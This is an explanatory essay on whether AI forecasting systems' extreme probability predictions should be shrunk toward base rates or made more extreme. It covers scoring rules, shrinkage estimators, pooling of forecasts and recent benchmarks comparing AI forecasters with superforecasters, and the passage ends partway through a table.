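# Should AI systems shrink their extreme predictions toward base rates?

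## What shrinking a forecast means and how forecasts are scored

Shrinkage means moving a prediction part of the way toward a central value, usually the rate at which similar events have happened in the past. Statisticians do it because an unusual prediction can come from unusual evidence or from a mistake, and they can't tell which from the prediction alone. AI systems now produce hundreds of thousands of probabilities for events such as interest-rate decisions, disease outbreaks and border clashes, and the people who run these systems have to decide whether to adjust the probabilities before passing them on.

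Suppose an AI system gives a 30% probability that a certain bank will fail this year, when about 1% of comparable banks fail in a year. Shrinking the forecast to near 1% would hide a valid warning if the system has correctly spotted a problem in the bank's accounts, but leaving it at 30% could cause a run on a sound bank if the system has misread them.

### Terms and scores

The 1% is a *base rate*: how often an event has happened among comparable past cases. Those cases, here the comparable banks, make up the *reference class*, which the forecaster has to choose. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report on a forecasting system that the investment firm Bridgewater built from large language models, gives a small example. One test question was whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. OpenAI's o3 model started from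 the record's fourteen-year survival, which implies a roughly 0.13% chance of its falling in any given week. But swimmers tend to break records at major meets, and the pool for one in Paris was opening for training that week. Weeks around a major meet are a different reference class from weeks in general, with a higher base rate. The model's final forecast was a 97% chance that Cielo would still hold the record, and he did.

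*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 30% chance, about thirty of them happen. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched the observed rates, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

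Calibration is not enough to make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A colleague who says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and is right about those frequencies, is just as well calibrated but has far more *resolution*, which is how well forecasts separate the cases in which the event happens from those in which it does not. Shrinking all of a forecaster's numbers with one formula and one fixed centre may improve calibration, but it leaves resolution unchanged, because the days that were at 90% still form a separate group with a new probability.

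The *Brier score* reflects both qualities. It is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Our two weather forecasters average 0.21 and 0.09. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens, which is a useful baseline for the scores below.

For the bank, a forecast of 30% receives a penalty of 0.49 if the bank fails and 0.09 if it survives. One case can't show which forecaster is better, so suppose the AI has flagged many banks at 30% and a rival has given each of them 1%. If 30% of the flagged banks fail, the AI's average penalty is 0.21 and the rival's is 0.29. If only 1% fail, the AI averages 0.094 and the rival about 0.01. Their averages are equal when 15.5% fail. Which forecaster scores better therefore depends on the failure rate among the banks this AI flags, rather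 than the base rate among all banks, and nobody knows that failure rate for a new system or a rare event.

Most corrections work on *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1−p). On this scale 50% is 0, 30% is −0.85 and 1% is −4.6. The scale stretches the ends of the range, where percentage points understate changes in the odds. Going from 1% to 2% is about as large a step in log-odds as going from 50% to 67%, because each roughly doubles the odds. New evidence multiplies the odds by a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as probable the evidence is if the event will happen as if it won't, and on a logarithmic scale this multiplication becomes addition. Going from 1% (odds of 1 to 99) to 30% (odds of 3 to 7) multiplies the odds by about 42, so an AI that makes this change is treating its evidence as about 42 times as probable for a failing bank as for a sound one.

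All of this concerns events that either happen or don't. A forecast of a quantity, such as next year's price of a commodity, can also be extreme by lying far from the present value, as a forecast of $180 does when the price is $100. A forecast can be extreme in one sense but not the other. A 99% probability that the price will stay within a dollar of $100 predicts almost no change, but it is far from the base rate if prices usually move by more than a dollar in a year.

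The usual counterpart of the Brier score for quantities is the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS. For a price forecast, it is the sum of the Brier scores for the probabilities that the price will end above every possible threshold, such as $101 or $102. When the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is its distance from the outcome, so a forecast of $180 scores 80 if the price stays at $100 and a perfect 0 if it reaches $180. A forecast that spreads the probability evenly from $100 to $180 scores about 27 in either case.

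### The correction and its centre

Shrinking a probability and making it more extreme are the same operation with a different setting:

new log-odds = log-odds of centre + *k* × (log-odds of forecast − log-odds of centre)

The centre is the one probability that the correction doesn't change. When *k* is below 1, the correction moves every other forecast toward the centre, which is shrinkage. When *k* is above 1, it moves them away from the centre, which is called *extremizing*. For quantities, the analyst can use the same linear formula without the logarithms. For example, halving the distance between a forecast of $180 and a present price of $100 gives $140.

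Psychologists use this line to describe how people distort probabilities. *Dissecting Bayes*, an experiment in which people judged probabilities from small samples of points, takes it from earlier work by Zhang and Maloney; its participants systematically overestimated the probability of small and medium intervals. *Prefrontal mechanisms combining rewards and beliefs in human decision-making* applies it to choices between uncertain rewards, where again one probability stays fixed and the slope determines whether the others move toward it or away from it. A correction reverses such a distortion. If a forecaster's log-odds are only 58% as far from some centre as they should be, multiplying that distance by a *k* of about 1.7 corrects them.

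That is close to what Bridgewater's system does. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge toward 50%, so an event with a true probability of 85% may get a forecast of 60%. They correct this with a *k* of √3, about 1.73, a value taken from Neyman and Roughgarden's work on combining experts' forecasts. They apply it through Platt scaling, which multiplies a forecast's log-odds by a slope and then adds a shift. An analyst can fit both to past results, but Alur and colleagues set the slope to √3 and the shift to zero, which centres the correction on 50%. Extremizing around 1% with the same slope would require a shift of about 3.4.

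Here is the bank's 30% under three corrections, with the Brier score that would follow in each event.

| Correction | New probability | Score if the bank fails | Score if it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Shrink toward 1%, *k* = 0.5 | 6% | 0.88 | 0.004 |
| Extremize away from 50%, *k* = 1.73 | 19% | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Extremize away from 1%, *k* = 1.73 | 87% | 0.02 | 0.76 |

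Shrinking the AI's forecast halfway toward 1% in log odds means taking the square root of its implied likelihood ratio, which reduces 42 to about 6.5. Multiplying the base-rate odds of 1:99 by 6.5 gives 6.5:99, or a probability of about 6%. Extremizing away from 1% instead raises 42 to the power 1.73, which gives a ratio of about 660 and about an 87% chance that the bank fails.

Both of those results follow from taking 1% as the centre, and "more extreme" has no meaning until a centre is specified. With 50% as the centre, extremizing a 30% forecast lowers it to 19%, because 30% is below 50%. For a rare event, this weakens the warning, whereas shrinking the forecast toward 50% would strengthen it, to about 40%.

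It also means that people who want to shrink toward the base rate and people who want to extremize around 50% would move a forecast in the same direction whenever it lies between the base rate and 50%. They disagree about forecasts above 50%. If the AI had put the bank's failure at 70%, shrinking halfway toward 1% would give 13%, and extremizing around 50% would give 81%. Alur and colleagues, who favour extremizing, acknowledge that it helps only when the original forecast is already on the right side of 50%. Even good warnings of rare disasters will often be on the wrong side.

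A bank supervisor who inspects every bank with a failure probability above 10% would act on three of the four probabilities in the table. The right threshold depends on the costs of a missed failure and a needless inspection, not on which of the four probabilities is most accurate.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

The human standard for AI forecasting systems goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that Tetlock was puzzled in the 1980s because highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Tetlock went on to score experts' predictions against events, and forecasting tournaments later identified a small group of people, the *superforecasters*, with consistently excellent records. Two ongoing competitions now measure AI systems against people of this calibre.

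The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, whose design Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe in *How well can large language models predict the future?* Every two weeks, AI systems receive 500 yes-or-no questions. The institute generates half of them by applying templates to data series, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots over a given month than the recent average. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, such as whether hostilities between India and Pakistan will cause at least 100 uniformed casualties by a set date. Because forecasters answer different questions, the institute adjusts the Brier score for difficulty. In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. On a straight-line projection, the models would match the superforecasters in November 2026.

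AI systems likely matched superforecasters earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind that were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which no AI had done before.

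Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the human forecasts came from a single round in July 2024 and that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated. It said they normally do better in teams that revise their forecasts as news arrives. The institute has conceded that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for the autumn.

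The company's other objection was that the AI systems might be copying market prices. On ForecastBench's main leaderboard, entrants receive the market price with each market question. Bastani and colleagues had already found that GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and that it had returned the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes the method used by Cassi, the leading system, as of January 2026. When Cassi's forecast differs a lot from the market price, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. This step improved the score by nearly 0.01. Cassi's forecasts on these questions were therefore not independent of the market, although this is not plain copying.

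In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) then compared entrants with someone who just repeats the price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, though Cassi and the superforecasters came close, and each would pass if tested alone. On an index where always saying 50% earns 50 points and higher is better, the institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have earned them 70.9. Dominus adds that resemblance to a price does not prove copying, and that the superforecasters had also seen the prices.

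*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), from Vaticinus Research, reports a similar result over 25 rounds. The information models added to the market price stayed near zero and did not increase with scale, while superforecasters added far more. The evidence on superforecasters is limited because it comes from one round, in which only 57 market questions had resolved by August.

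The dispute matters here because a forecasting system that relies on the market has already shrunk its forecasts toward a central value, the market price. Such a system will seldom produce a bold forecast of its own, so its good score is little evidence of how to treat bold forecasts. Moreover, half of the market questions are priced within five percentage points of 0 or 100%.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs the other competition, *FutureEval* (2026), which combines a leaderboard of models given the same fixed prompt, tournaments for bots built by outside developers, and a human benchmark of hand-picked "Pro" forecasters. Some questions are about quantities, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts so that bots can't copy them, but a bot can still use a market price it finds elsewhere. The prompt for Metaculus' in-house bots also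 includes a reminder that good forecasters put "extra weight on the status quo outcome", so anyone who shrinks those bots' answers toward the base rate may be shrinking them a second time.

The team of top bots trailed the Pros by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, puts the latest gap at 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot. De Neufville (2026), who works with one of the competing companies, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a separate tournament, in August 2026.

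Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, though "about level" fits the tournament results better. He makes an exception for progress in AI itself, which top forecasters, both human and AI, have kept underestimating. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, a forecast he counts among their failures. An AI forecaster that matches the best humans can therefore still stay too close to precedent in a field where precedent is a poor guide.

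There are four main views on what to do when such a system produces an extreme number. The cautious view is to shrink it by default, on the grounds that most startling forecasts turn out to be errors and the base rate is the best protection against them. Researchers who pool forecasts have often argued for making the pooled number more extreme, because an average of many hedged opinions is too hedged. A third view is to leave strong warnings alone, because evidence of a rare disaster has to move the probability a long way before anyone notices it, and a routine discount would remove just the forecasts that matter most. The fourth is to set both *k* and the centre from the system's track record rather than choosing either in advance.

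## The case for shrinking extreme forecasts by default

The cautious view starts from people's habit of making forecasts as extreme as their impressions, even when they know that such impressions predict poorly. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) give the example of an editor who likes a novel's manuscript more than 95% of recent books of its type. If asked about sales, he would probably put the novel in the top 5%, even though he would admit that book sales are very hard to predict. His forecast should take that difficulty into account. It should be the average for the novel's category if his impressions are worthless, match his impression if they are perfect, and fall between the two otherwise.

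The reason to shrink extreme forecasts is *regression to the mean*. Firms that did exceptionally well last year will, as a group, do somewhat worse this year, because some of them were lucky and luck does not carry over. Similarly, the manuscripts that most impress an editor include some that will sell and some that merely suited his taste. Kahneman and Tversky report that experts ignore regression about as readily as anyone else, and that knowing the statistics does not prevent the mistake.

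### Kahneman and Tversky's correction

Their remedy has five steps. The expert chooses a reference class, estimates the average and spread of its outcomes, makes an intuitive forecast for the case at hand, judges how predictable such outcomes are, and moves the forecast toward the class average. The expert measures predictability by the correlation between past forecasts and outcomes, which is 0 for useless forecasts and 1 for perfect ones. To correct the forecast, the expert multiplies its distance from the class average by that correlation.

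Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its kind average 4,000. He has no records from which to calculate the correlation between his forecasts and actual sales, but he thinks he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so Kahneman and Tversky rescale the 80% to 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 and use that as a rough substitute for the correlation. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies.

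The 80% is the weak point. Kahneman and Tversky warn that experts tend to overrate their predictive power, because outcomes look obvious in hindsight and confirmed hunches are easy to remember. They also acknowledge that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure.

Kahneman and Tversky agree that a forecaster who follows this procedure will almost never predict anything exceptional, which an expert might object to. They reply that a fallible forecaster can correctly predict a few exceptional outcomes only by wrongly labelling many other cases exceptional. They think these false alarms do too much harm in most situations.

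But an extreme outcome is still possible when the best guess is moderate. Under standard assumptions, the range of plausible outcomes for a single case is √(1 − *r*²) times as wide as the range for the whole class, where *r* is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.6, it is still 80% as wide. If the editor's impressions and the sales both follow bell curves, the novel he placed in the top 5% has about a one in five chance of reaching the top 5% in sales. That is four times the base rate, even though his best guess should come down a good deal. Anyone who shrinks a forecast of a quantity and discards the range around it loses that information.

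### How much to shrink

The right amount of shrinkage follows from two quantities: how much the true values differ from one another, and how large the forecaster's errors are. Suppose that the true values in a reference class vary around a mean *m* with variance *A*, the signal variance. Each estimate is the true value plus an unrelated error, and the errors have variance *D*, the noise variance. The analyst forecasts

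*m* + *w* × (estimate − *m*)

and has to choose the weight *w*. A low weight throws away part of the real difference between this case and the mean, and a high one lets in more of the error. The average squared error of the forecast is

(1 − *w*)² × *A* + *w*² × *D*

which is smallest when

*w* = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

If the signal and noise variances are equal, the weight is one half, and shrinking cuts the average squared error in half. If the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, no other way of adjusting the estimate gives a lower average squared error. The same reasoning applies to probabilities on the log-odds scale. An AI system whose log-odds had equal signal and noise variances would need a *k* of 0.5, the correction that lowered the bank's chance of failure from 30% to 6%.

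This weight is the square of the correlation between estimates and true values, whereas Kahneman and Tversky shrink by the correlation itself. The two rules are consistent because they start from different numbers. The editor starts by converting his impressions into sales forecasts that vary as much as real sales do. Raw estimates vary more than the true values because they include noise, so they need more shrinking. When the noise and the true values have equal variance, the correlation is 0.71 and the right weight is 0.5, so multiplying a raw estimate's distance from the mean by 0.71 would shrink it too little.

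Shrinking all estimates by the same proportion is right only when errors and true values both follow bell curves. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, examined a large set of expert forecasts with known outcomes and found that the errors appear to be very fat-tailed, meaning that enormous misses are far more common than under a bell curve. If errors have fatter tails than the true values, the most extreme estimates are the most likely to be large errors, and they should move proportionally further toward the mean than mild ones. They should move proportionally less if the true values have the fatter tails, and the case for leaving strong warnings alone rests on that possibility.

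### Estimating the weight from a batch of forecasts

The formula needs the signal variance, which a forecaster new to a subject does not know. In 1961 the statisticians James and Stein published an estimator that gets around the problem by using many estimates at once. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, explain how it works and test it on real data. The analyst needs at least three estimates, scaled so that each has a noise variance of 1, and then proceeds as follows:

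1. Choose a centre, which can be any initial guess.
2. Square each estimate's distance from the centre and add up the squares. Call the total *S*.
3. Divide the number of estimates, less two, by *S*. The result is the share of each distance to remove.
4. Move every estimate toward the centre by that share, stopping at the centre if the share comes out above 1.

The spread of the estimates shows how much of their variation is noise. If all the true values were at the centre, the estimates would differ only by their errors, *S* would be small, and the formula would on average remove the whole distance. If the true values differ with variance *A*, *S* is larger, and the formula removes 1/(1 + *A*) of the distance on average, which is the noise variance divided by the total variance. This leaves each estimate with the same weight as before, on average, without anyone having to know *A* in advance.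 Statisticians call this approach *empirical Bayes* because it takes the prior distribution from the data.

Surprisingly, James and Stein's guarantee holds even if the true values don't resemble one another. Shrinking always gives a lower expected total squared error than the raw estimates do. The gain is tiny if the true values lie far from the centre and very large if they lie close to it.

Efron and Morris tried the method on 18 major-league baseball players, using each player's batting average over his first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to estimate his average for the rest of the season. They shrank the estimates toward the group's own average, which requires subtracting three rather than two in step 3. The formula removed 79% of each player's distance from that average, on a scale that equalized the noise. The total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the shrunken estimate was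 closer for 15 of the 18 players.

| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunk | Shrunk with a cap | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .351 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .329 | .298 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .287 | .222 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .218 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .194 | .200 |

Roberto Clemente, at the top of the table, is one of the three players for whom shrinkage did slightly worse. Efron and Morris wanted an unusually good hitter in the sample as a hard test, and they knew from earlier seasons that he was one. The guarantee covers the total error across players, not each player's error. In the worst case, the expected squared error of the shrunken estimate for an exceptional player could be 4.6 times that of his raw average.

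Their compromise is to cap how far the formula can move any one estimate. The cap in the table reduces that worst case from 4.6 to 1.52 and keeps 80% of the expected overall gain. It gave a much better estimate for Clemente, but the total error for the 18 players was somewhat higher than with full shrinkage. A looser cap had a lower total error than either. A cap can also shrink an estimate too little. Thurman Munson started so poorly that even full shrinkage left his estimate far too low, and the cap left it even lower.

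The estimates in the baseball test were all about equally noisy. Efron and Morris also studied rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic disease, in 36 cities in El Salvador, where sample sizes differed a lot. The city with the highest rate had 29% more infections than expected from its residents' ages, but that figure was very uncertain, and shrinkage reduced the excess to 3.5%, moving the city from first place to twelfth. The next city's excess of 21% was about eight times as precise, and it fell only to 19%. Unlike a single *k*, a correction based on the noise in each forecast can reorder forecasts, and so can improve resolution as well as calibration.

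### Picking the most striking forecast

People rarely see a random selection of forecasts. An AI system might assess a hundred banks and send a supervisor only the most alarming result, which is more likely than the others to be an overestimate.

Suppose someone makes 100 estimates with equal signal and noise variances and picks the largest. On average, that estimate will be about 3.5 signal standard deviations above the mean, but the true value will be only about 1.8 above it. With 10,000 estimates, the figures are about 5.4 and 2.7, so a wider search finds cases that really are more extreme but also widens the gap between the estimate and the true value. The decision analysts Smith and Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* because it affects anyone who chooses the option with the best estimated value.

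Inspecting the bank with the highest estimate may still be sensible, because a bank whose true risk lies 1.8 standard deviations above the mean is a better target than one picked at random. But the raw estimate of 3.5 overstates that risk. A supervisor who has already shrunk each estimate by the right weight, here one half, does not need to correct again for having searched for the highest one, since half of 3.5 is about 1.8. If the supervisor takes the raw estimate at face value, the error will grow as the AI system covers more banks.

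### Testing whether forecasts are too extreme

The right weight is measurable wherever there are past forecasts to check. The analyst plots actual changes against forecast changes and fits a straight line:

actual change = *a* + *b* × forecast change

If the slope *b* is 1, an extra percentage point of forecast growth goes with an extra percentage point of actual growth. If the slope is 0.5, it goes with only half a point of actual growth, so the forecasts are too extreme. If the slope is above 1, the forecasts are not extreme enough. The slope is the best *k* for correcting later forecasts, as long as the forecaster and the subject don't change.

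*Do Analysts Overreact?* (De Bondt and Thaler, 2012) applied this test to security analysts' forecasts of company earnings and found slopes below 1, meaning that earnings tended to change by less than the analysts had predicted. Analysts' long-term growth forecasts show a similar pattern. The companies they expect to grow fastest have usually been growing fast already. That growth then slows, and the analysts cut their forecasts.

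Those slopes support shrinking analysts' forecasts, but they do not show why the forecasts were too extreme. The analysts may have overreacted, or they may have gained something from standing out. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, cite research suggesting that professionals may have incentives to be more extreme than accuracy warrants. A reader should discount the forecasts either way, but only overreaction gives a reason to expect the same slope from a forecaster who has nothing to gain from attention.

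Such tests also provide less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. A recession lowers the earnings of thousands of companies at once, so thousands of forecasts for one year may amount to little more than one test of whether analysts predicted the recession.

### Forecasters who called extreme events

The management researchers Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting a crash or an unlikely hit may be a sign of poor judgment. Extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts one. Forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to make such predictions, Fang says in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*. One such success may therefore not be a good reason to exempt a forecaster from shrinking extreme predictions.

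The equal-variance example shows how strong this effect can be. An outcome counts as extreme here if it lies more than two standard deviations above the mean, which happens about 228 times in 10,000. Two forecasters see the same noisy estimates, and one repeats them while the other moves each one halfway to the mean.

| In 10,000 forecasts | Repeats the estimate | Halves its distance from the mean |
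|---|---|---|
| Predicts an extreme outcome | 786 times | 23 times |
| Is right when doing so | 145 times | 14 times |
| Average squared error | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The first forecaster has ten times as many famous successes as the second, but twice the average squared error. An employer who hired on successes alone would pick the less accurate one. Caution also has a drawback, since the second forecaster's best guesses miss 94% of the extreme outcomes in the table. How much that matters depends on whether anyone was relying on those guesses to warn them.

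Denrell and Fang report that their model fits two laboratory experiments and a set of professional forecasts from a *Wall Street Journal* survey of about 50 economists. According to a newspaper account reproduced in FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011), they took predictions from July 2002 to July 2005 and called a prediction extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. Economists with a better record of calling extreme outcomes had a worse record overall. In an interview, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), Denrell says that the analyst with the most correct extreme calls, six, was also the least accurate analyst. That analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

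Denrell also describes Sung Won Sohn, who was among the few to foresee high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. Sohn credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, which convinced him that people had money to spend. In the two previous rounds he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

This is useful evidence against trusting a forecaster because of one or two spectacular successes, but it is weaker support for shrinking toward base rates. Denrell and Fang measured extremeness by distance from other economists' forecasts, so their results support moving toward the consensus, which can be far from the base rate. The three years they studied included no US recession, so pessimists had little chance to be right about something important. FT Alphaville notes that the consensus tends to miss even ordinary recessions. It also defends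 the economist Nouriel Roubini's 2006 warning about a housing collapse, arguing that his reasoning about how the damage would spread would have been valuable even if the recession had been milder.

Denrell says he and Fang chose the *Journal* survey because its forecasters had no incentive to be optimistic. But Mitchell and Pearce study the same panel with the idea that forecasters may have had incentives to be extreme, so it is not settled whether those economists were overreacting or seeking attention.

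### Conservatism as a general rule

*Golden Rule of Forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015) makes the broadest argument for caution. Its rule is "be conservative", meaning that a forecast should be consistent with everything known about the situation and about forecasting methods. The paper derives 28 guidelines from this rule and reviews 105 papers with relevant experimental comparisons, 102 of which support the guidelines. Following a single guideline reduced forecast errors by 31% on average.

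Most of that evidence is not about shrinkage. Some of the guidelines tell forecasters to break a problem into parts, to combine independent forecasts or to use all the important variables, and a forecaster could do any of these and end up with a bolder number. The guidelines closest to shrinkage have smaller or thinner support:

| Guideline | Average error reduction | Papers measuring it |
|---|---|---|
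| Modify the trend if a series is variable or unstable | 12% | 8 |
| Modify the trend if it conflicts with known causes | 31% | 1 |
| Modify the trend if the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back | 43% | 1 |
| Modify seasonal adjustments that vary a lot between years | 4% | 2 |
| Modify seasonal adjustments based on few years of data | 15% | 2 |
| Modify estimated effects to reflect uncertainty | 5% | 1 |

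The evidence therefore suggests a modest benefit from shrinking trends and effects when the data are noisy. It does not show that shrinking every extreme forecast would reduce errors by a third, and it does not cover probabilities. In a draft of the paper, Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2014) say they consider only point forecasts (single best guesses) and do not address how to assess uncertainty.

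Armstrong and colleagues had started with a rule much like default shrinkage, which was to predict less change when there is more uncertainty. They gave it up because it sometimes contradicted the evidence. They argue that if a poor country has greatly reduced its barriers to trade and investment, cutting its growth forecast back toward the old rate is not conservative, because what economists know about such reforms points to faster growth. This matters for AI forecasts too, because the old growth rate is a base rate, but one from before the reforms. A better reference class would be countries that have made similar changes.

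### Forecasts that were too timid

Shrinking forecasts by default assumes that they are usually too extreme, but the forecasts in some old business surveys were not extreme enough. Bossons and Modigliani (1960), in *The Source of Regressiveness in Surveys of Businessmen's Short-Run Expectations*, examined several surveys in which companies predicted their own sales, shipments or employment. They called the answers "systematically yet preposterously regressive" because companies kept predicting changes much smaller than those that followed.

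Part of this apparent timidity can be an illusion. Good forecasts always vary less than outcomes, because outcomes include surprises. The forecaster in the earlier table who halves every estimate's distance from the mean is perfectly calibrated. When she predicts a rise of one unit, the average rise is one unit. But in the cases where the outcome rose by two units, her average prediction was only one. She looks timid there only because the cases were sorted by outcome instead of by prediction, which is why the slope test has to put the forecast on the right-hand side of the equation.

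Bossons and Modigliani's equations use the forecast as the dependent variable. *Predicting box office with and without markets* (McKenzie, 2013) found that, among 141 releases, an online game and a prediction market overestimated the takings of films that earned little and underestimated those of hits. This finding has the same difficulty, because even the best possible forecasts would show some of this pattern.

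The business surveys do contain better evidence of timidity. In the late 1940s, Dun and Bradstreet, a business information company, asked firms how their sales in the coming quarter would compare with the same quarter a year earlier. In 1949, after a sustained fall in sales, firms predicted a smaller drop than had already taken place. For instance, if sales are already 15% below last year's level, predicting that they will be 5% below it next quarter implies a sudden recovery. Bossons and Modigliani compared these forecasts with changes the firms had already seen, so hindsight cannot explain the result.

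The economist Albert Hart tried to correct railroad shippers' forecasts by enlarging the changes they predicted. Bossons and Modigliani judged the corrected forecasts a great improvement on the published ones, which had done worse than a crude extrapolation. But assuming that shipments would stay at the previous quarter's level, adjusted for the season, worked better still. The shippers' forecasts had stayed too close to the previous year's level, when the previous quarter's was a better baseline. Shrinking them further toward the previous year's level would have made them worse.

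*Time Span of Forecasts and Predictive Accuracy* (Zarnowitz, 1967) compared five sets of economists' forecasts of US output from 1947 to 1963, each from a different source. Twelve months ahead, four sets were too low on average, by about $4 billion to $13 billion, and the fifth was too high by $10 billion. Zarnowitz suggests that forecasters grow more cautious as they look further ahead. That caution is reasonable if they move toward the economy's normal growth rate, but a forecaster who moves toward no change will be too low in most years, because the economy usually grows.

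Zarnowitz's figures are average errors, which could come from either a wrong slope or a constant bias, so they do not give the right *k* for any of the five sources. They do show that cutting every predicted increase would have helped with one source and hurt with the other four. AI forecasters may differ in the same way. The language models behind Bridgewater's system hedged toward 50%, and under the slope test a forecaster that does this needs a *k* above 1.

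## The case for making pooled forecasts more extreme

The average of several forecasts is often too close to the centre, even when no single forecast is. The statisticians Ranjan and Gneiting showed in 2010 that averaging the probabilities of well-calibrated forecasters gives an underconfident result. Researchers who pool forecasts have responded by extremizing the average, which means moving it closer to 0 or 1. Kahneman and Tversky's advice to make forecasts less extreme was meant for a lone expert, whose bold forecast may be a mistake. Several people who lean the same way for different reasons have better grounds for a bold forecast than any one of them.

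### Why averages come out too moderate

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives two explanations, and the first is random error. Probabilities can't go above 100%, so errors near the top of the scale mostly lower the average. Suppose the evidence supports a 95% chance, and three people forecast 99%, 95% and 81%. The high and low forecasts are about equally far from 95% in log-odds, but the average of the three is 92%. Near the bottom, the same errors raise the average, so forecasts of 1%, 5% and 19% average 8% when the right answer is 5%. The median is still 5%, and so is the result of averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability.

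The second explanation is that forecasters often know only part of the evidence, and sensible ones make less extreme forecasts as a result. The average is then about as cautious as a typical member's forecast, although the group may have most of the evidence between them. Taking the median or averaging log-odds doesn't fix this, because everyone in the group has been cautious. Baron and colleagues suggest that comparing the mean with the median could, in principle, separate the two effects.

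The second effect matters more for some questions than for others. Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012), in *The Good Judgment Project*, distinguish between uncertainty that nobody can remove and uncertainty due to one person's ignorance. They say that experts on exchange rates do no better on average than ordinary readers of the *Wall Street Journal*, so pooling the experts' forecasts would recover little private knowledge. When an election in an obscure country is rigged, someone knows the result but most people don't, so the average forecast can be far too moderate.

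The two explanations also differ on where forecasts are pulled. Random error pulls the average toward 50%, the middle of the scale. Missing information pulls a forecast toward what a person would say without special knowledge, which INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes as the base rate. Ungar and colleagues write that people who think themselves ignorant should move toward 50%, which is good advice only for events that happen about half the time. For a rare event, random error can make the average too high while missing information makes it too low.

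### Two forecasters and a 10% base rate

Suppose an event has a base rate of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Two forecasters each see a signal with a likelihood ratio of 4. That raises the odds to 4 to 9, so each forecasts about 31%.

If the signals are independent, meaning that one gives no information about the other once the outcome is known, their likelihood ratios multiply. The odds become 16 to 9, so the correct pooled forecast is 64%. The average is still 31%. Extremizing that average around 50% with a *k* of 1.73 lowers it to 20%, further from the correct forecast, just as it lowered the bank's 30% to 19%.

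Putting the centre at 10% repairs this. With a *k* of 1.73 the pooled forecast becomes 55%, and with a *k* of 2 it becomes exactly 64%. In general, if *N* forecasters share a base rate and have independent evidence,

pooled log-odds = log-odds of base rate + *N* × (average log-odds − log-odds of base rate)

because each forecaster's evidence adds its own distance from the base rate. The formula also handles evidence that conflicts. If one signal multiplies the odds by 4 and the other divides them by 4, the forecasters say 31% and 3%. Their evidence cancels out, and the formula returns 10%, whereas the average of the two probabilities is 17%.

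But if both forecasters saw the same signal, the second forecast adds no information and the right answer stays at 31%. The table shows the average Brier score each method would get over many such cases.

| Pooling method | Forecast | Score if the signals are independent | Score if both saw one signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 31% | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Extremize around 50%, *k* = 1.73 | 20% | 0.43 | 0.23 |
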